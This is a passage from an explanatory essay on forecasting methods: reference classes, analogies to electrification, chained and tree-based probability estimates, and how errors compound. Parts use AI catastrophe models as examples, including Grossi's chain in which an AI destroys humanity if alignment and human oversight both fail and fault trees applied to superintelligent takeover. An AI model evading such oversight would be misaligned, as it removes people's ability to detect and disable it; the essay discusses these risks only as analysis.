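Hanson still proposed a reference class, made up of predictions of events that the predictors had described as unlike anything before. He would check what fraction came true and how long they took, and other features of the predictions could go into a regression. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would show. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in "n". Nobody had a ready-made list of predictions of unprecedented events either, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and their thesis would affect whether they more easily remembered the successes or the failures.

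In his answer, Hanson agreed that leaving out data because you know which way it points can bias the result. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat their problems as unique even when they have relevant statistics.

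Yudkowsky was right that the evidence for the outside view comes from cases like curriculum projects and doesn't automatically apply to a reference class invented for the occasion. Hanson's linear models don't supply the missing evidence, because their reputation rests on repeated problems with recorded outcomes. But the lack of a good reference class doesn't make a causal story about AI any more reliable. Hanson's dataset might have been worth building if someone with no stake in the answer had applied a rule written in advance. That would have addressed the worry about selective memory, but not the one about how he chose the class.

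The argument continued for years. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He described three classes that people could use for self-improving AI:

| Class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | No transformation |
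| Jumps in the rate of growth (Hanson's choice) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | An economy that doubles every one to two weeks |
| Changes in how complex things get designed (Yudkowsky's own) | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts that assume continuity will be far too cautious |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their reference class was the right one. Yudkowsky's test was whether the new case resembles the past cases as closely as those cases resemble each other. A student's late assignments pass this test, because the next assignment is much like the earlier ones. *The Outside View's Domain* makes the same point about Kahneman's cases, which Yudkowsky thought were almost as alike as flips of one coin. None of the classes in the table comes close to meeting that standard.

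Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He saw the inside and outside views as a continuum, on which outside views rely more on surface features of known value and inside views on longer chains of inference. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes their resulting positions. For truly new problems, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions from it. Hanson worried that it is far too easy to make up new mechanisms and theories. Yudkowsky's restriction to loose conclusions partly addresses that worry, but it gives up the dates and percentages people usually want from a forecast.

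### Kokotajlo's case against "outside view"

By 2021 many people were using "outside view" to mean much more than Kahneman had. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including reference class forecasting, extrapolating a trend, intuitively averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounded like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, a well-known forecast of AI timelines, appeared on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view.

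Kokotajlo complained that people were giving these other methods credit that only reference class forecasting deserved. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He wanted people to name the method they meant instead, and he was happy for them to use any of the methods where it suited the problem.

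Some readers defended the term "outside view". One argued that the items on the outside list all rely on patterns in what has happened, while the inside list deals with mechanisms. Another found that remembering to take an outside view often improved their judgments, and thought a permanent ban on the term went too far. A third pointed out that even the best reference classes require judgment, since predicting this year from the past ten assumes that this year is like the others. Yudkowsky worried that a ban would change nothing, because people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting" and pick the class that gave them the answer they wanted.

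Kokotajlo establishes that evidence for one method can't support the others. He doesn't show, or try to show, that the others are worse. His own example was the first Moon landing, which engineers achieved by modelling the physics, with no earlier landings to consult. Defenders of the broad distinction reasonably argue that it is a useful reminder to think about patterns, but thinking about patterns doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kokotajlo seems to have the better argument on the practical question. When a forecaster says "reference class", the listener can ask which class and why.

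### Will AI spread like electricity?

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI's economic effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had major effects. They present this as a median outcome and give no probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People start using the products, and finally organisations, institutions and laws adapt to them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Users have to learn what a tool is good for, and firms have to change how they work. Regulation can block changes that everyone knows are worthwhile. American air traffic control, for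 instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made that part efficient.

The usual historical evidence is the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, the History News Network explains, a single huge engine drove the whole production line, so builders stacked the floors around it and all the drive belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor still had the same building and routine, and gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and workers and managers who knew how to run it. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the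 other things a firm has to pay for before a new technology is worth much.

American factories and homes took decades to electrify. In 1899, according to Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) puts the motors' share at 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

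Steam and computing followed a similar course. The IMF (2025) cites research by the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered sectors were at first a small share of the economy. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives a delay of nearly fifty years for steam in the United States. DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that computers didn't produce their productivity surge until the late 1990s. But three technologies, all chosen from among the successes, are an analogy rather than a reference class. They are good evidence to expect a delay wherever organisations have to change, but much weaker evidence of how many decades it will last.

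### The evidence on AI so far

Unlike factory motors, ChatGPT didn't require anyone to put up a building or string a cable. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the internet of the 1990s, when people waited for computers to get cheaper and learned gradually as connections improved. A new AI feature now reaches hundreds of millions of people almost at once. They accept that this has probably made adoption slightly faster, but argue that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

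Survey results on AI use depend heavily on the question. Gallup reports that half of American workers had used AI at work as of the last quarter of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Pew asked in September 2025 whether people did at least some of their work with AI, and 21% said they did. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that this accounts for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

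Narayanan uses that last figure to show how far adoption has to go. Generative AI reached it within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took fifteen years to approach 5% of factory power. Hours of work and horsepower are different kinds of measure, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is spreading as slowly as electricity did.

The effects on productivity are harder to interpret. By one growth-accounting estimate, software and software research contributed half of the 2% annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. The estimate's authors take this as a sign that AI already shows up in the statistics, but the estimate covers software in general, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, which makes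 him more puzzled that he can't see economic growth or job losses from it.

People who expect a slow transition like electricity's would predict small effects in 2026, and so would people who expect a sudden transformation in 2028. The lack of disruption so far is evidence against forecasts that it would have happened by now, but it does little to help us choose between the slow forecast and a fast one with a later date.

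AI's capabilities have meanwhile improved very quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the research organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people. The length of task that AI systems can complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Williams also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and that others have independently verified it.

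Neither result contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about what happens after the invention stage. Mathematicians can check a proof without hospitals or banks changing how they work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, adds that the tasks easiest to turn into benchmarks tend to be the least like real professional work, so rapid progress on benchmarks can overstate progress in practice. Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its economic effects need separate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", but say he has conceded that his predictions about social effects mostly weren't even in the right direction.

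### If AI speeds up its own adoption

In earlier cases, the main cause of the delay was complementary work that the technology couldn't do itself, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. AI systems can write software, including the software that connects them to a company's records, and can teach people how to use AI. If AI can do much of the complementary work, this cause of delay may be weaker for AI than it was for earlier technologies.

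Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. Williams cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a continuing loop. The METR assessment makes that claim look too confident, though it doesn't show a self-sustaining loop.

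Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI are outside the systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. Even if a model writes perfect code, its users may still have to wait for a regulator's decision. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to adapt its models to jobs such as recommending pesticides. That suggests adoption still needed a lot of human effort, although better AI might take over such work too.

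The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do. Suppose a technology would normally take 40 years to spread, with 20 years of design, integration and training followed by 20 years of waiting for laws, contracts and habits to change. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 2 + 20 = 22 years. Even if the first part takes no time, the total is still 20. But if only 5 of the 40 years are spent waiting, the same speedup brings the total down to 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real split. We can't estimate it from the history of electrification, because electric motors didn't do any of the design work.

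### Checking an analogy

Anyone who comes across an analogy in a forecast can test it with a few questions.

1. What rule picks out the past cases, and what else fits the rule? Try to find a case that fits and turned out differently.
2. Are the past cases as much like the new one as they are like each other? If they aren't, the comparison may still suggest what to look for, but it can't supply a percentage.
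3. What caused the earlier outcome, and is that cause present now? For factories it was largely the need to rebuild. For a bank adopting AI, it might be the time a regulator takes to approve automated lending.
4. When does the clock start and stop? Electric motors took about 36 years from their first factory use to overtake steam, and 45 to reach 78% of capacity. AI's clock could start in 1956, in 2012 when deep learning took off, or in 2022 with ChatGPT.
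5. How far does the forecast move with a different comparison that is just as reasonable? If one implies five years and the other forty, the honest forecast covers both.
6. What would count against the analogy, and by when? It is best to decide this before looking at the data. For electricity, one such result would be large productivity gains at firms that had bought AI tools and reorganised nothing.

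## How a chain of steps is turned into a forecast

When nothing in the past is enough like a technology to give a base rate, a forecaster can still ask what would have to happen for it to arrive. In the lorry battery example, four things had to happen, and multiplying their probabilities gave 31%. A careful chained forecast takes a bit more work than multiplying probabilities.

The forecaster first states the outcome and the deadline precisely enough that a stranger could later check them. "The battery succeeds" is too vague, while "a dealer sells a new lorry with this battery by the end of 2036" is precise enough. She then lists only the steps that the outcome requires. Investment from a vehicle maker would help the battery company, but one of the four successful chemistries in her records had no such investor. So she should let the investment raise her estimates for the listed steps instead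 of multiplying by its probability.

Next she puts the steps in order, usually by when they would happen, and estimates how likely each one is, given that the earlier ones have happened and how much time they took. If the company needs nine of its ten years to get a factory working, it has one year left to win over a lorry maker.

She multiplies the estimates, and then adds the probability of getting there some other way:

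P(outcome) = P(chain succeeds) + P(chain fails) × P(another route works, given that the chain failed)

Suppose that if the company's own plan fails, there is a 10% chance that a bigger firm buys the design and brings it to market in time. The total probability is then 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.10, or about 38%. If every step on the list is necessary, there is no other route and the second term is zero. Forecasters who call every step necessary can therefore leave that term out, which is a good reason to check their claim.

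### Chains, trees and stories

A single chain covers only the case in which every step happens. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI this way, by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. An event tree also covers the cases in which a step doesn't happen. The analyst starts from one event, here the working laboratory cell, and draws two branches at each step, one where the step happens and one where it doesn't. The probabilities of all the paths through the tree add up to 100%.

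| Where the attempt ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The cell wears out too soon | 0.2 | 20% |
| The factory can't make it in quantity | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| The price stays too high | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 17% |
| No lorry maker adopts it, or regulators refuse | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 8% |
| Lorries go on sale | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 31% |

The tree makes it easier to notice that a failure might not be final. If the price stays too high, a government subsidy might make up the difference. If that has a 25% chance of happening, and adoption then has the same 80% chance, this route adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success.

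A fault tree works backwards from an event the analyst fears to its possible causes, and then to the causes of those causes. Suppose the event is a battery fire in a lorry. A fire occurs only if a cell overheats and the safety cut-off fails, so she multiplies those two probabilities. A cell overheats if the charger has a fault or the cell has a defect. With a 2% chance of a charger fault and an independent 1% chance of a defect, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. If the cut-off fails 5% of the time, the chance of a fire is about 0.15%.

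That figure assumes that the failures are independent. If half of all charger faults also disable the cut-off, the chance of a fire rises to about 1%, seven times as high, even though the charger is no less reliable.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reports that Barrett and Baum had already applied both kinds of tree to a takeover by superintelligent AI. Koessler and Schuett think that trees alone may be too simple for AI catastrophes, in which technical failures and economic and political events would all affect one another. They encourage companies to consider cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is and how the events are correlated. An analyst who did this for the lorry might have noticed the link between the charger and the cut-off.

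A narrative scenario such as *AI 2027* follows one path in detail. That path can be among the likelier ones and still account for only part of the outcome's probability. In the battery tree, a story about the subsidy would cover about a tenth of the total chance of success. Multiplying the probabilities of every event in that story would give the probability of the story, which would be tiny, but lorries could still go on sale some other way. A detail that turns out wrong counts against the broader forecast only if the other paths also needed it.

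Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on its probability. This approach is sensible for deciding what to prepare for, but a government dividing a budget between several dangers will still need rough probabilities.

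### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, built a single chain of ten steps. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which had also published Davidson's report. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that can perform "nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and take human cost to mean $25 an hour. They stress that this definition is demanding, since it excludes a system that outperforms people at everything but costs too much to run, as well as a cheap system that is good at only some jobs.

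| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
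| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The step with the lowest probability concerns the cost of inference, the computing that a finished model uses to do its work. That cost depends on how many operations the system needs to do an hour of human work and on how cheaply chips can perform them. The number of operations was very uncertain, and if it is high, chips have to become much cheaper by 2043.

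They gave fast learning a 40% probability because an algorithm that could master any job in principle would be of little use by 2043 if it needed decades of practice. Some jobs may be learnable only through slow, expensive feedback in the real world. Sanders gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken much longer than teenagers to learn to drive.

The 46% for chips and power reflects how long it takes to build chip factories and power plants. Having enough chips and power is a separate requirement from low cost. A system that did an hour of human work for $25 still couldn't do nearly all the world's work if there were only enough chips to run a few million copies.

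The same two forecasters put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. Sanders guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought", reasoning that ten more years would help with everything from building factories to recovering from setbacks. He pictures the probability following an S-shaped curve, very low at first and much higher later.

Davidson's central figures were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, much higher than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's for the near term but lower for the century. The main reason is probably that the two models spread probability differently over time. Davidson's basic formula puts more of it in the early years, whereas a chain puts very little there because every step has to be complete before anything counts as success. Davidson's definition also covered only cognitive work, which makes his target easier to reach, but that can't explain why his figure for 2100 is lower.

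### How the inputs determine the result

The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 0.58, meaning that ten steps at 0.58 each would give the same product. A mean of 0.79 would give a forecast of 10%, and a mean of 0.93 would give 50%. Many people would struggle to say whether a given step deserves 58% or 79%, yet that difference changes the forecast by a factor of about 25.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that anyone who forecasts more than 10% has to give the steps probabilities that feel unreasonably high. The five derailment steps in the table have a mean of 0.82 and a product of 38%, while the five technical steps have a mean of only 0.40. If the derailment figures stay as they are, the technical steps need to average 0.77 to bring the forecast to 10%. Someone impressed by recent progress could defend a figure that high for several of them, though probably not for all five. A forecast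 of 50% would require changing the derailment figures, because even if all five technical steps were certain, the forecast would be 38%.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism appeared in the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. The argument for it drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, so it read like an estimate of whether the whole project was feasible. But the next step, put at 40%, separately accounted for the risk that the algorithms would exist but take too long to learn. If the 60% already includes that risk, multiplying by 40% counts it twice, and removing the second step raises the forecast to 1%.

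The same commenter thought that automated research could drive the automation of physical work, so success with the algorithms would make cheap robots much more likely. Others extended this point to the whole chain, arguing that if the early steps go well, the later ones should too.

The probabilities of dependent steps can be multiplied as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps. In the forum discussion, the reply was that the 46% for chips and power was already conditional, but that there was a limit to how much help from AI it could assume. If training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI can't help build the chip factories needed to train it. Only its predecessors can help, such as better narrow AI or a human-level system that is expensive to run, and according to the reply, those probably would not cause explosive growth in the construction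 of factories and power plants.

The critic agreed to some extent but argued that the requirements for transformative AGI are so demanding that a world that met them by 2043 would probably have had very capable AI for some years beforehand. Sanders agrees that AGI would rapidly speed up progress toward transformative AGI, so they disagree about how early AI would start to help and whether it would also speed up physical work such as pouring concrete. METR's later judgment that AI is speeding up AI development doesn't settle this, because it concerns research on models.

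If we side with the critics and raise the robot step to 90% and the chips and power step to 80%, the forecast rises only to about 1%. The first three steps have a joint probability of 3.8%, so the forecast can't exceed that, however much success in those steps raises the probability of the later ones.

Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Transformative AGI by this definition needs robots, because nearly all valuable tasks include physical ones. But people who want to know when AI could do most office work, or when it could become dangerous, don't need that step. Sanders says the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than the odds of transformative AGI, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of AGI in a weaker sense. The requirement for faster-than-human learning is more doubtful. A system that took ten years to learn a trade could still meet the deadline if it started by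 2033, because its owners could then copy the trained system as often as they liked.

Another critic questioned the derailment steps, which together imply a 62% chance that something derails progress. The critic argued that if the five technical steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do happen, they will probably finish just before the deadline. That would leave hardly any time for a derailment afterwards, so 62% would be far too high. Sanders replied that transformative AGI already exists once the five technical steps have happened, and that the derailments come earlier and interfere with those steps. He also thanked the critic for naming actual stages instead of just invoking the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's term for making something look improbable by listing many stages.

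His reply makes the multiplication valid but changes what the table means. If robots, chips and everything else have arrived by 2043, nothing can have derailed them, so the probability of avoiding derailment given the steps above should be close to 100%. The product makes sense only if we read the table from the bottom up, as a 38% chance of no derailments and a 1.1% chance of completing the technical steps if there are none. The 60%, the 40% and the other technical probabilities must then exclude all delays from war, regulation, depression and so on. If they include some of those delays, the forecast counts them twice.

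Accepting every objection at once means dropping the learning step and the derailments, and using the higher figures for robots and for chips and power. The forecast then becomes 0.6 × 0.16 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 7%. That is 17 times the original figure but still fairly low, because it includes the 16% for inference cost. Raising that to 80% as well gives 35%. So the critics' points about structure make a real difference, but the cost of running the system matters more than any one of them.

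### How the steps look in 2026

The cost step concerns the cost of having a system do an hour's worth of human work. AI companies charge much less for a given level of performance than they did in 2023, but they charge by the amount of text a model handles, so their price lists don't give this figure. In an invented example, a system uses $40 of computing on each attempt at a job that takes a skilled person eight hours, and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $80, or $10 per hour of human work. If someone also has to spend $60 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost rises to $200 per success, or $25 an hour, and the system saves nothing compared with the threshold.

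Companies already pay for AI systems to write software, which suggests that the cost is acceptable for some work. But the step covers nearly all valuable tasks, including those that no system can yet do, whose cost can't be measured. The 16% estimate looks low for routine office work, but it is too early to judge it for the full range of tasks.

The algorithms step looks more likely than it did in 2023, given METR's results on software tasks. But neither those results nor the recent claims of AGI show that the algorithms can handle nearly all valuable work. Even treating this step as certain would only raise the original forecast from 0.4% to 0.7%.

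Benchmark results are less helpful for the learning step. They usually measure what a model can do after training, and give little evidence of how long it would need to learn a job through real-world practice.

For robots, the available evidence is mostly other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of 2025, forecasts for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from about fifty years away to about five, even for definitions that include robotics. But in the large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two groups may be answering different questions, and we can't tell from either group's figures how much a capable robot costs or how long it can work without help.

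The direction of chips and power is a little easier to see. Companies have greatly increased their spending on data centres since 2023, and Sarma and colleagues count such investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But the companies are building to run today's AI services and train the next models. Whether the world will have enough chips and electricity for AI to do nearly all work in 2043 depends largely on factories and power plants that nobody has started to build.

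Any of the five derailments could still happen before the deadline. If none has happened so far and the 62% risk is spread evenly over the twenty years from 2023, getting through the first three years raises the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 44%, which hardly affects the result.

If the algorithms, learning and cost steps were all completed, the original table would give a 10% chance of completing the rest. That would be too low if those three were completed well before 2043, because the remaining steps would have more time than the table assumed. It therefore helps to decide in advance what would change an estimate. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers for anyone who expects AGI to take a long time: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both would mainly change the estimates for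 the algorithms and learning steps. For the robot step, a comparable trigger might be a robot that does an ordinary warehouse or cleaning job for a year, with little supervision, at less than $25 an hour.

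## How error grows as steps are added

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast was very sensitive to its ten inputs. The effect of ordinary errors on a result depends on the number of steps and on whether the errors are in the same direction. Most of the chains below are invented, so we know their true probabilities and can measure each forecast's error exactly.

### Errors in the same direction

Suppose every step in a chain has a 90% chance of happening, given the earlier ones, and a cautious forecaster puts each at 80%. For six steps the true probability is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and her forecast is 0.8⁶, or 26%. For ten steps the truth is 35% and she says 11%. If every estimate is the true probability multiplied by the same factor b, then after n steps

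forecast = bⁿ × true probability

Here b is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The forecast is about half the true value after six steps, less than a third after ten, and less than a tenth after twenty. The error is easy to miss because 80% and 90% sound alike. It is more obvious if she writes down the chance of failure at each step, which she has put at 20% instead of 10%.

Optimism compounds in the same way, but the error is limited when the steps are likely, because no probability exceeds 100%. A forecaster who treats six 90% steps as certain overstates the result by a factor of 1.9, the most she can. If she halves each step to 45%, her forecast is 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of 64. Optimism can cause much larger overestimates when the steps are unlikely. Someone who puts six 10% steps at 20% each overstates the result by a factor of 64.

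### Errors in both directions

Most forecasters guess some steps too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel. Logarithms make the combined error easy to calculate because they turn multiplication into addition. If we define the error in a step as ln(estimate/true probability), a perfect estimate has an error of zero and one that is 22% too high has an error of 0.2.

Suppose these errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the error in the whole chain is

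s√n

With s = 0.2 and n = 10, that is 0.63, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.63, or about 1.9. So if ten steps each have a true probability of 70%, the outcome has a probability of 2.8%, and a typical forecast might be 1.5% or 5.3%. If all ten errors had been in the same direction, the ratio would have been e², or about 7.4.

Independence is a lot to assume when one person makes all the estimates. If she believes that engineers usually find a way, she will probably be too high on several steps at once. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two steps. The total variance then includes n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of ρs², so the standard deviation becomes

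s√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and ten steps, this is 0.2 × √55, or 1.48, and the typical factor rises from 1.9 to 4.4.

| Number of steps (s = 0.2) | Typical factor, ρ = 0 | Typical factor, ρ = 0.5 | Typical factor, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 18 | 55 |

(These factors are only rough for steps close to certainty, because nobody can overestimate a 90% step by 22%.)

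A real forecaster will probably make both kinds of error. Assigning 80% to steps whose probability is 90% gives a bias of 0.12 per step on the logarithmic scale, which is smaller than the random error of 0.2. But the bias grows in proportion to n, while independent random error grows with √n, so in a long chain even a small bias outweighs a larger random error. The bias is already larger after three steps, and after ten it is 1.18 against 0.63.

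### Steps that depend on each other

The events in a chain can also be related, so the estimate for the whole chain can be wrong even when the estimate for each event on its own is exactly right.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to some technology. In a favourable world each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in an unfavourable world each has a 10% chance. Taken on its own, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The true probability is

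0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27

or 27%, which is 17 times as high. The simple product ignores what each success reveals about the world. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the world is favourable rises from 50% to 90%, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The third has 89%, and the other three have about 90% each. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and so on gives the correct 27%.

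The forecaster also has to change her estimates enough at each step. Suppose she sees that the steps are related but raises each estimate only half as far as she should, to 66% for the second step and about 70% for the rest. Her forecast is then 8%, less than a third of the right answer.

Dependence can also make a series of failures more likely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail. First, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Second, humanity bans the research. Third, under alignment, the AI's goals keep it from destroying us. Fourth, under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable systems with the goal of destroying us. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

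Grossi points out that our best methods of oversight will probably use AI, and those methods won't work if nobody can align AI. If they account for half of oversight's 50% chance of success, that chance falls to 25% when alignment fails. The probability of catastrophe becomes 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) He then divides oversight into three equally likely kinds, one that relies on alignment, one that relies on a research ban and one that relies on neither. Only the last can still work once the other safeguards have failed, so the probability of catastrophe becomes 10.4%.

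These corrections are right only if the original 50% described oversight in general. The model's input is the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has already failed. Someone who estimated that carefully would already have allowed for the loss of AI overseers, so Grossi's adjustment would count it twice. His figures are more useful as a warning that people may write down 50% without thinking about the condition.

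He also describes a link between safeguards that is harder to allow for. In his scenario, governments try to ban AI research after a frightening accident, and the research loses its funding. By the time the ban fails, the methods for controlling AI are out of date. The step "the ban fails" covers both this scenario and one in which nobody tried a ban, but oversight is more likely to work if nobody tried one.

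### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain also has to be combined with any other routes to the outcome. For several independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If an outcome can be reached by four independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. A forecaster who studied only one route would estimate 5%. If no two routes can succeed together, the total is 20%. If they all succeed or fail together, for example because all four need the same cheap material, the total is 5%.

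People who list routes can therefore mistakenly count one route as several. They can also overestimate the probability of each route, although this bias doesn't compound as it does along a chain. If the four routes really have a 2% chance each, the total is 7.8%, and estimates of 5% each make it 2.4 times too high, about the same as the 2.5-fold error for each route. But on a long list, guesses that each seem too small to dispute can combine to make an outcome look likely. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a total of 64%, compared with 33% at 2% each.

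Leaving safeguards off the list has the opposite effect, because each extra safeguard makes catastrophe less likely. Grossi considers adding a catch-all for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range, so any probability of catastrophe has to be conditional on an assumption about it.

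That would be too pessimistic for an ordinary technology. The forecaster in the battery example could get a base rate for the catch-all by looking at past chemistries that reached the market and counting how many got there by a route their developers hadn't planned. Nobody has a comparable record for surviving extremely powerful AI.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far, the forecasters in the invented examples have given a single number for each step. A forecaster often has only a range in mind, and she might reasonably ask whether she can use the middle of it.

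Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, and that learning which is true for one step would tell her nothing about the others. The product of the six probabilities could range from one in a million to 53%. Its mean is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Its median is much lower, at 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07%, which is the result when three steps are at 90% and three at 10%.

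The two differ so much because high and low values don't cancel out. A 10% step divides the product by ten, and no later step can raise it again, since even a certain step leaves it unchanged. Most combinations therefore give tiny products. All six steps are at 90% in only one case out of 64, but that case accounts for more than half of the mean.

She should use the mean to bet on whether the outcome will happen. Across many chains like this one, it would happen about 1.6% of the time. The median describes a typical chain, but most of the successes would come from atypical ones.

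The whole distribution matters when the forecast is a count and the question is whether the count is zero. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, studied the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The equation multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The Fermi paradox is that best guesses for these factors often give a large number, yet we have found no sign of any other civilisation.

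Sandberg and colleagues began with a simplified example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Each factor was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that such a galaxy is empty would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The mean was still 100 civilisations, but the median works out at about nine, and quite a few draws gave far less than one.

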